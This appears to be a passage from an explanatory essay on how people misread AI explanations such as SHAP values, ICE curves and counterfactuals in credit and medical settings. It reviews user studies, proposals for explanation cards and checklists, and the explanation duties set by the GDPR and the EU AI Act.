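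*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports similar preliminary results. People overestimated how much Shapley explanations told them about other cases, as their test scores showed. They also wrongly believed that knowing which features were relevant was enough to work out how to change the outcome. Counterfactuals drew attention to the features a person could change and made people significantly worse at generalising, so a company could use them to divert attention from the rest of the model.

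### How people fill the gaps

These tests show that people go beyond the information in an explanation, but not how they arrive at their answers. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people at length to find out. All had applied for a credit card, and none had formal training in machine learning.

The interviews concerned "Alex", who had asked for a higher credit limit. A neural network gave him a score of 31 out of 100, and he needed 50. Participants saw a chart of SHAP values, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, the researchers asked which features had affected his score most, whether a given feature had raised or lowered it, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50. None of the three explanations contained enough information to answer all four questions.

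Everyone read the stated information correctly. When the information was missing, they rarely said so and instead made up a rule for getting it:

- Four of the nine used the SHAP values to predict what would happen if a feature increased. One said of three features with negative values that "we need to increase them".
- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones.
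- All nine ranked the features by the slope or shape of their ICE curves, and all nine expected other applicants' curves to look like Alex's.

The rule about ICE curves can fail, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose a model adds up the effects of its features. Alex's score rises by 2 points for each percentage point of payments he makes on time, and falls by 0.5 points for each percentage point of his available credit that he uses. His curve for on-time payments is therefore four times as steep as his curve for credit used. But if he and the average applicant both make 90% of their payments on time, his SHAP value for on-time payments is 2 × 0 = 0. If he uses 80% of his credit and the average is 40%, his SHAP value for credit used is −0.5 × 40 = −20, so the feature with the flatter curve is the one that lowered his score.

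Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term from software engineering. A programmer can use a well-designed tool without knowing how it works, until something happens that she can understand only by looking inside. Similarly, anyone can read what an ICE curve shows, but a reader has to know how the software made the curve to see why its slope doesn't measure importance.

The interview questions may have encouraged some of the inventions. The question "Which three features had the biggest impact" sounds as if it has an answer, and people don't like to disappoint an interviewer. Still, the participants explained their reasoning aloud and gave definite rules rather than guesses.

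Showing participants all three explanations together did not reliably help, even though the explanations answer all four questions between them. Participants tended to pick a favourite explanation and use it for everything. One had ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as proof that the curves show importance. Another found the SHAP chart confusing and ignored it.

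A chatbot that answered each question with the right explanation did not reliably correct the misreadings either. One participant read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had provided the missing information but had not explained why the participant's inference was wrong.

### Teaching people the limits

Research on education suggests that a text corrects a mistaken belief more often when it includes the mistake, the reason it is wrong and the right answer than when it includes only the right answer. Xuan and colleagues built a second chatbot on this principle. If someone looking at an ICE curve asks which feature matters most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't show this because it varies one feature while holding the others fixed. It then shows a SHAP chart and explains why that is the right chart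 to use.

A language model, GPT-5.1, interprets the questions and writes the replies. It works from a prepared description of what each explanation is for, how the software makes it and what readers can't infer from it. Ordinary code calculates the charts, so the language model can't invent the numbers. The model still makes mistakes, and in a check of 100 user questions it chose a suitable tool for 83.

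The researchers then tested the chatbot online with 316 people. About half saw SHAP charts and the rest saw ICE curves. Within each half, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group could also question a chatbot that explained the limits but offered no other explanation, and a third had the full chatbot. Everyone practised on two applicants and then answered ten questions about two new ones without a chatbot. Four questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

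| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated, right explanation supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| SHAP, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| ICE, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

Without help, people with SHAP charts recognised unanswerable questions about as often as by guessing, and people with ICE curves recognised only one in six. Stating the limits raised both figures by about 20 percentage points. Also supplying the right explanation raised them further, especially for ICE. Even then, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

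Seeing a second explanation helps people recognise the limits of the first. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the contrast makes the difference clear. Someone who has seen a measure of importance may find it easier to accept that a slope isn't one. This matters for schemes that add written information, such as the explanation cards that Günther's group proposes, because a note about limits may leave the reader's question unanswered.

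People who had only the limits explained also rated the SHAP chart as less detailed than people who had no help did. The rating recovered among people who used the full chatbot. A company that cares mainly about customer satisfaction would therefore have some reason not to mention the limits, even though the lower rating was arguably more accurate.

Anyone who answered "cannot tell" to all ten questions would score 60%, more than either group without help or the ICE group that learned only about the limits. So the chatbots might just have made people more cautious. But people who had become too cautious would get more of the answerable questions wrong. With SHAP charts, accuracy on these questions rose in both chatbot groups. With ICE curves, it was 13.4 points higher with the full chatbot than without help. People had therefore learned, at least to some extent, to tell which questions could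 be answered.

The overall SHAP figures also don't quite match the separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions. With four answerable and six unanswerable questions, those results give overall figures of 44.3% without help and 71.6% with the full chatbot, while the paper reports 49.3% and 76.0%. The total improvement is about 27 points either way, but the gain from supplying the right explanation, on top of stating the limits, would be about 10 points instead of 14.5.

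A bigger worry is that the practice closely resembled the test. The researchers told both chatbot groups to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and suggested questions to ask. One suggested question, whether the chart shows which factors matter most for all applicants, was almost identical to a test question. These groups also spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without help. Some of their improvement may have come from the hint and the extra time, and nobody tested whether it lasted beyond the session.

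The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same instructions and spent similar amounts of time with their chatbot. It supports the claim that stating the limits and supplying the right explanation works better than only stating the limits. There is less support for the claim that doing both works better than only supplying the right explanation. That claim rests on the nine interviews, because the online test had no group whose chatbot only supplied explanations.

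None of the participants in these studies had anything at stake. They judged invented or anonymous cases for a modest payment, mostly online, and most finished within half an hour. Someone whose own loan is at risk might read more carefully or ask someone at the bank, but might also be more eager to find advice in a chart that contains none. We can't tell from these experiments which is more likely, so their percentages are poor estimates of how often real applicants misread explanations. The mistakes are probably real, because they appeared in interviews as well as multiple-choice tests, and trained data scientists make some of them too.

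### The dispute over user studies

Most new explanation methods are never tested in studies like these. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) bases the figure in its title on a search of the literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure was 11%. Both figures are low, but the share evidently depends a good deal on which papers are included and what counts as a test.

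Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, argue that running more user studies will not be enough if the studies are bad. They examined 607 papers that included user studies. Most of these studies were hard to reproduce, did not discuss their limitations, and had no baseline or placebo explanation. The participants and tasks also had little in common with the people and decisions that the methods were for. Pičulin and colleagues want higher standards, more credit for researchers who meet them, and less reliance on evaluations that involve no people, because they think explanations exist to meet the needs of society and a formal score can't show whether they do.

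Freiesleben and König said in 2023 that not every paper needs human subjects. They separate what counts as an explanation from which explanations are good for a particular person. They think philosophy and mathematics can deal with the first question, and only the second requires experiments on people. They also think a purely formal evaluation can be enough once earlier studies have tested the same type of explanation on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't object to user studies but want clear definitions first.

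The work on misreading needed both mathematics and observation of users. Xuan and colleagues could mark "cannot tell" as the right answer, and so distinguish a misreading from an insight, only because the mathematics of ICE curves and SHAP values shows what each can establish. But from the mathematics alone, a dashboard with all three explanations would seem to solve the problem, since it contains every answer. The researchers had to watch people use one to learn that they still misread it.

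Pičulin's standards also show how such studies could improve. The online credit study had a baseline group but no placebo. If another group had spent seven minutes with a chatbot that explained how banks set credit limits, the researchers could have separated the effect of the corrections from that of extra time and attention. Chromik's study needed a group that took the test without seeing any SHAP values.

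Studies closer to real use are slow and expensive, and their results can be discouraging. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) describes a series of these studies, in which popular methods failed to improve people's performance on the tasks that had motivated the methods. This is a harder test than the ones in this section, because an applicant could learn what a SHAP chart does and doesn't show and still be no better at deciding what to do about her loan.

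## What should those who supply explanations state and check?

Unlike most applicants it refuses, a bank can test its model. Several recent proposals would therefore require whoever supplies an explanation to test it first and state which conclusions it supports.

Günther and colleagues make the most detailed of these proposals, an explanation card that accompanies an explanation and lists which conclusions hold for the model and which do not. The idea comes from model cards and datasheets, which document models and data sets. No single template works for every method, so the group designed one card for counterfactuals in lending and another for SHAP values in medical diagnosis.

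### What the applicant takes for granted

The bank has told the 32-year-old applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She might plan to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions people tend to make about such advice. In the table, f is the model's score, t is the lowest score that wins approval, x0 is the applicant and xC is the counterfactual.

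| Assumption | What she expects | Formal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | More than $14,000 also works | f(xC + any increase in the balance) ≥ t |
| Stability of the counterfactual | The advice still holds when she is older and earns more | Every feature has a lower and an upper limit around xC, and f(x) ≥ t for all x within the limits |
| Stability around the input | Similar people get the same advice | Every feature has limits around x0, and f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (xC − x0)) for all x within the limits |

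A random forest can break all three. Suppose a forest has three trees and approves an applicant if at least two of them do. The first tree approves balances of $12,000 or more, the second approves balances between $10,000 and $14,500, and the third approves balances of $16,000 or more. At $14,000 the first two trees approve her, so she gets the loan. At $15,000 only the first does, so the bank refuses her again. At $17,000 the first and third approve her, and she gets the loan.

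Günther and colleagues found similar behaviour in a forest of 20 trees that they trained on Californian census data to predict high incomes. In their example, working more hours than the counterfactual suggested could undo the favourable prediction. A single decision tree trained on the same data behaved as people would expect. The person who receives the counterfactual can't tell which kind of model produced it.

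A counterfactual is uninformative about continuous models without further guarantees. Günther and colleagues prove that either kind of stability makes it informative. Monotonicity alone does not, because it covers only one line through the space of possible applicants, and a randomly drawn person will almost never lie on that line.

### The card for a refused loan

The example card uses a decision tree trained on South German credit data, with savings in Deutschmarks (DM). It tells the applicant that

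- the system refused the loan because she has no savings, and she should open a savings account and put 100 DM in it,
- this advice holds for any savings above 100 DM, as long as she doesn't open a checking account,
- her housing and any other loans make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependants might, and
- similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings, get the same refusal and the same advice.

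Few people would guess the condition about the checking account. Someone who knew only the counterfactual might well open both accounts on the same visit.

On a second card, for income predictions, the advice for a person with a bachelor's degree who works 25 hours a week is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours. The advice holds only if the person's education does not go beyond a master's, so a doctorate might undo the favourable prediction. Such a condition is useful advice and could also be grounds for complaint about the model.

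The loan card still leaves some questions open. Age appears only in the last item, so a 26-year-old can't tell whether the advice will hold after her next birthday. The card also doesn't fully define "similar" or guarantee that the bank will still use the same model when she reapplies.

For a decision tree, a program can read the limits from the leaves. Suppose one leaf refuses everyone aged 30 to 40 with less than $9,000, and another approves everyone under 36 with at least $13,000. The 32-year-old's counterfactual of $14,000 falls in the second leaf, so her plan to reapply at 34 would work, but waiting until 36 might not. To find out who else can use the advice to add $10,000, the program subtracts that amount from the second leaf's minimum, which gives people under 36 with at least $3,000. It then takes the overlap with the first leaf, which is everyone aged 30 to 35 with at least $3,000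 but less than $9,000.

Useful guarantees are harder to give for forests than for single trees, because a region where no tree changes its answer is the overlap of one leaf from every tree, which may be tiny. Günther and colleagues used forests mainly for illustration and built their counterfactual cards from single trees. The tree behind the income card has a depth of 10 and can have up to 1,024 leaves, so few people would want to read it instead of the card. But the examples don't show that a bank with a more complex model could offer its applicants equally useful guarantees.

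### The card for a SHAP value

In the medical example, a model predicts heart disease, and a 43-year-old patient has a SHAP value of −0.22 for age. A doctor may assume that similar patients have similar values. If a chart shows values near zero for 53-year-olds, she may also conclude that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk generally rises with age.

Similar patients do not always have similar SHAP values. In a random forest of 100 trees, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose neighbours of almost the same age had both positive and negative values for age. They call SHAP values locally stable in a region around the patient if, for every feature j and every patient x in the region,

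|φj(x) − φj(x0)| ≤ εj

where φj is the SHAP value and εj is a stated tolerance. Since SHAP values add up, the prediction can then vary within the region by no more than the sum of the tolerances.

Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with such a guarantee are informative if the tolerances are small enough, but this requirement on their size is weak. For a prediction of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, tolerances totaling 0.69 would satisfy it. The doctor would then know only that the predictions for similar patients lie between 0.01 and 1. A useful card therefore has to report the tolerances, not just state that the values are stable.

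Even stable SHAP values can mislead if features interact. For one patient, the neighbours' SHAP values for age rose with age, but the patient's own predicted risk fell as age increased. Changing the patient's age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and a chart of the SHAP values for age doesn't show those changes. The chart shows how age affects the prediction only if the model is additive, like a GAM made of single-feature curves.

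Few complex models are additive everywhere, but one may be nearly additive around a particular patient. To check this, a program can measure how much each SHAP value varies among patients who share the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of d features, an additive model can approximate the original in the region with

mean squared error ≤ d² × ε

With 10 features and a variance of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01, so the typical error in the score is 0.1 or less.

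The card describes the region at the top and then gives a chart for each feature, with the SHAP values of the patient and his 50 nearest neighbours and a line fitted through them. Two dotted lines show how far the prediction can depart from this pattern. To draw them, the program varies the feature for each patient, as in an ICE curve, and shifts each curve so that it passes through that patient's SHAP value. The dotted lines follow the highest and lowest of these curves. The doctor can read the chart as showing roughly how age affects the prediction if the dotted lines are close together, but a wide gap is a warning against that reading.

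This would have revealed a problem with the SHAP values for the lender's formula, 2·x1·x2 + x3, which don't show that x1 matters only in combination with x2. When the region consists of all eight possible applicants, the dotted lines for x1 lie at −3 and 3, while those for x3 coincide.

The card has weaknesses. The region in the example covers men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol from 157 to 325 mg/dl, which is a broad definition of "similar patients". The dotted lines are guaranteed only for the patients the program checked, and only if one feature changes at a time.

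### Untested on users and limited to tables

Günther and colleagues leave testing both cards on users to future work. The closest evidence is the online credit study by Xuan's group, in which stating an explanation's limits helped people, and supplying the right explanation as well helped more. The SHAP card does some of both. But a doctor using it must interpret points, a fitted line and a band for every feature, and many of the data scientists in Kaur's study misread simpler charts. The loan card has a better chance of being understood because it is short and uses ordinary language.

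The paper gives no running times. For a single tree, the loan card requires little more than looking up two leaves. A SHAP card with 10 features and 20 values of each would require about 10,000 predictions to draw the dotted lines for 51 patients, plus the calculation of the SHAP values. That is a modest amount of computation for a tree-based model, and software can fill in the text from a template.

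For a large language model, 10,000 runs per explanation would take a lot of computation, and it isn't clear what the card would describe. Sarpong and Commey point out that the "features" of a prompt could be tokens, sentences or whole documents, and that the output is text instead of a single score. Günther and colleagues designed their cards for tabular data, and anyone who wants to use them for language models has to answer such questions first.

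### Three other proposals

Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist in July 2026 for studies that use feature attribution. Its ten items ask authors to state

1. the model and the exact output they are explaining,
2. what counts as a feature,
3. the reference data,
4. what it means for a feature to be absent,
5. the path or sampling method,
6. which mathematical properties the method has,
7. the approximation error and random seeds,
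8. the result of a test with a randomized model or randomized data,
9. a measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and
10. the known failure modes that apply.

They fill it in for a credit model with 14 features. The attributions are SHAP values for the probability of default, calculated against 1,000 records from the training data. Under the last item, they warn that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the SHAP values understate their joint effect. They also claim that the example has no sampling error, which is true only relative to those 1,000 records, since another 1,000 could give slightly different values.

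This checklist would help most when two studies appear to disagree. The lender's refused applicant got different SHAP values depending on whom the lender compared her with, and anyone who knew the reference data could see why. The last item should also make authors more cautious about some common claims. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that said a one-unit increase in a feature would change the prediction by the size of its attribution, which standard methods don't support without further assumptions. But the checklist doesn't cover who will read the attribution or what they want to know. The list is Sarpong and Commey's proposal, not an agreed standard.

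A study can complete the checklist and still use a method that assigns importance to suppressor variables. Tests on data with a known right answer are better at catching this. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, a workshop paper by Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), lists several such benchmarks. In one, researchers added artificial lesions to brain scans, so they knew which parts of the image an explanation should highlight. Others use images in which the colours of certain object parts determine the class, or texts balanced for gender.

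Haufe and colleagues argue that expert opinion can't replace such tests, because experts may not know about a pattern the model has found or may hold false beliefs about the subject. Even a study in which explanations improve decisions doesn't prove the explanations correct, because users may have adapted their judgement to earlier, incorrect ones.

The tester has to decide what counts as the right answer. Sarpong and Commey describe a test in which researchers plant words in the training texts as shortcuts, confirm that the model relies on them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. A method does well on this test if it finds what the model uses, whereas Haufe's standard requires it to find what is associated with the target. Both tests evaluate a method in general, so an applicant can't use them to check whether her own counterfactual is stable.

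Moshkovitz and colleagues include a checklist for research papers in their position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It asks whether a paper

- defines its goal precisely, in terms of the intended use and audience,
- makes claims that an experiment could refute,
- tests whether the explanations are faithful to the model,
- describes a concrete application, and
- evaluates the method with people in its intended setting, or with a substitute validated for that task.

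This would catch a method justified only by the claim that it "helps trust". It would also raise questions about explanations that are accurate but useless. In one of the group's examples, a heatmap correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map wouldn't help her decide what it is or what to do next.

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to the possible objection that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because its predictions kept getting more accurate, and that explanation research has no equivalent. They accept that a single paper may be unable to meet all five criteria. Explanation cards do well on purpose and audience but do not yet meet the last criterion.

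| Proposal | Intended for | Error it would catch | Error it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation card | the person who gets the explanation | advice that works at $14,000 but fails at $15,000 | credit for a suppressor |
| Attribution checklist | authors and reviewers | comparing SHAP values that use different reference data | an attribution that doesn't answer the reader's question |
| Test with a known answer | developers of methods | credit for a suppressor | one unstable explanation from a generally good method |
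| ICML checklist | authors and reviewers | a method with no defined use | a bank's misuse of a well-designed method |

The proposals complement each other, but all are voluntary. A bank that benefits from a vague explanation has little reason to adopt any of them unless the law requires it.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that software makes on its own and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Where the law permits such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22 gives the person the right to contest them and to have a human intervene.

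The key ruling on what counts as meaningful information is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally and, citing trade secrecy, declined to say more. But the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit, so the Austrian court saw clear signs that the agency's information did not match the facts.

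The GDPR still covers the agency's score, even though the phone company made the final decision. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value the agency had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data lead to the same value. These intervals resemble the limits on an explanation card because they show how much a person's data can change without affecting the score. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose a list of scores from the surrounding year, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check the information.

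The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system works and of its result. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement. The words "actually applied" should rule out a plausible justification that has little to do with the real decision. According to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, trade secrecy doesn't prevent disclosure to a court or authority, which must then weigh the interests on both sides.

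### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for credit assessment. Günther and colleagues discuss two of its articles. Article 13 requires the company that supplies such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

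Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions that a bank employee makes based on the system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the Act's duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The explanation rules now apply as follows:

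| Rule | Date of application |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | already in force |
| AI Act, Article 13, for uses listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 13, for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | not postponed by the Omnibus |

Article 86 appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the Omnibus neither amends it nor lists it among the postponed provisions. But the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably face a legal dispute over whether it applied yet.

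Under the amended Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when these duties begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank could therefore keep using an old credit model without taking on the new duties, although the GDPR would still apply to its automated decisions.

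### No express duty to disclose the limits

None of these provisions expressly requires anyone to state what an explanation leaves out. Article 13 comes closest, because the instructions for a high-risk system must describe its limitations and give the information needed to interpret its output. But these instructions go to the bank or hospital, not to the applicant or patient. They also concern the limits of the system's performance, and counterfactual explanations of a very accurate model can still fail after a small change.

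A court could interpret the existing wording as requiring more. If a bank advises an applicant to save $14,000 and then refuses her when she has $15,000, she could argue that the explanation was never "meaningful". The bank might answer that it had accurately described a counterfactual and that the law also requires it to be concise. A short card like the German one could meet both requirements, while the SHAP card, with its chart for every feature, would be harder to defend as concise. Günther and colleagues say only that their cards could help companies comply.

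Technical standards may settle more of this than the courts do. European standards bodies are writing standards for high-risk systems, and companies that follow these standards will be presumed to comply with the Act. The standards could require a statement of limits with every explanation. But they are late, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for the postponement.
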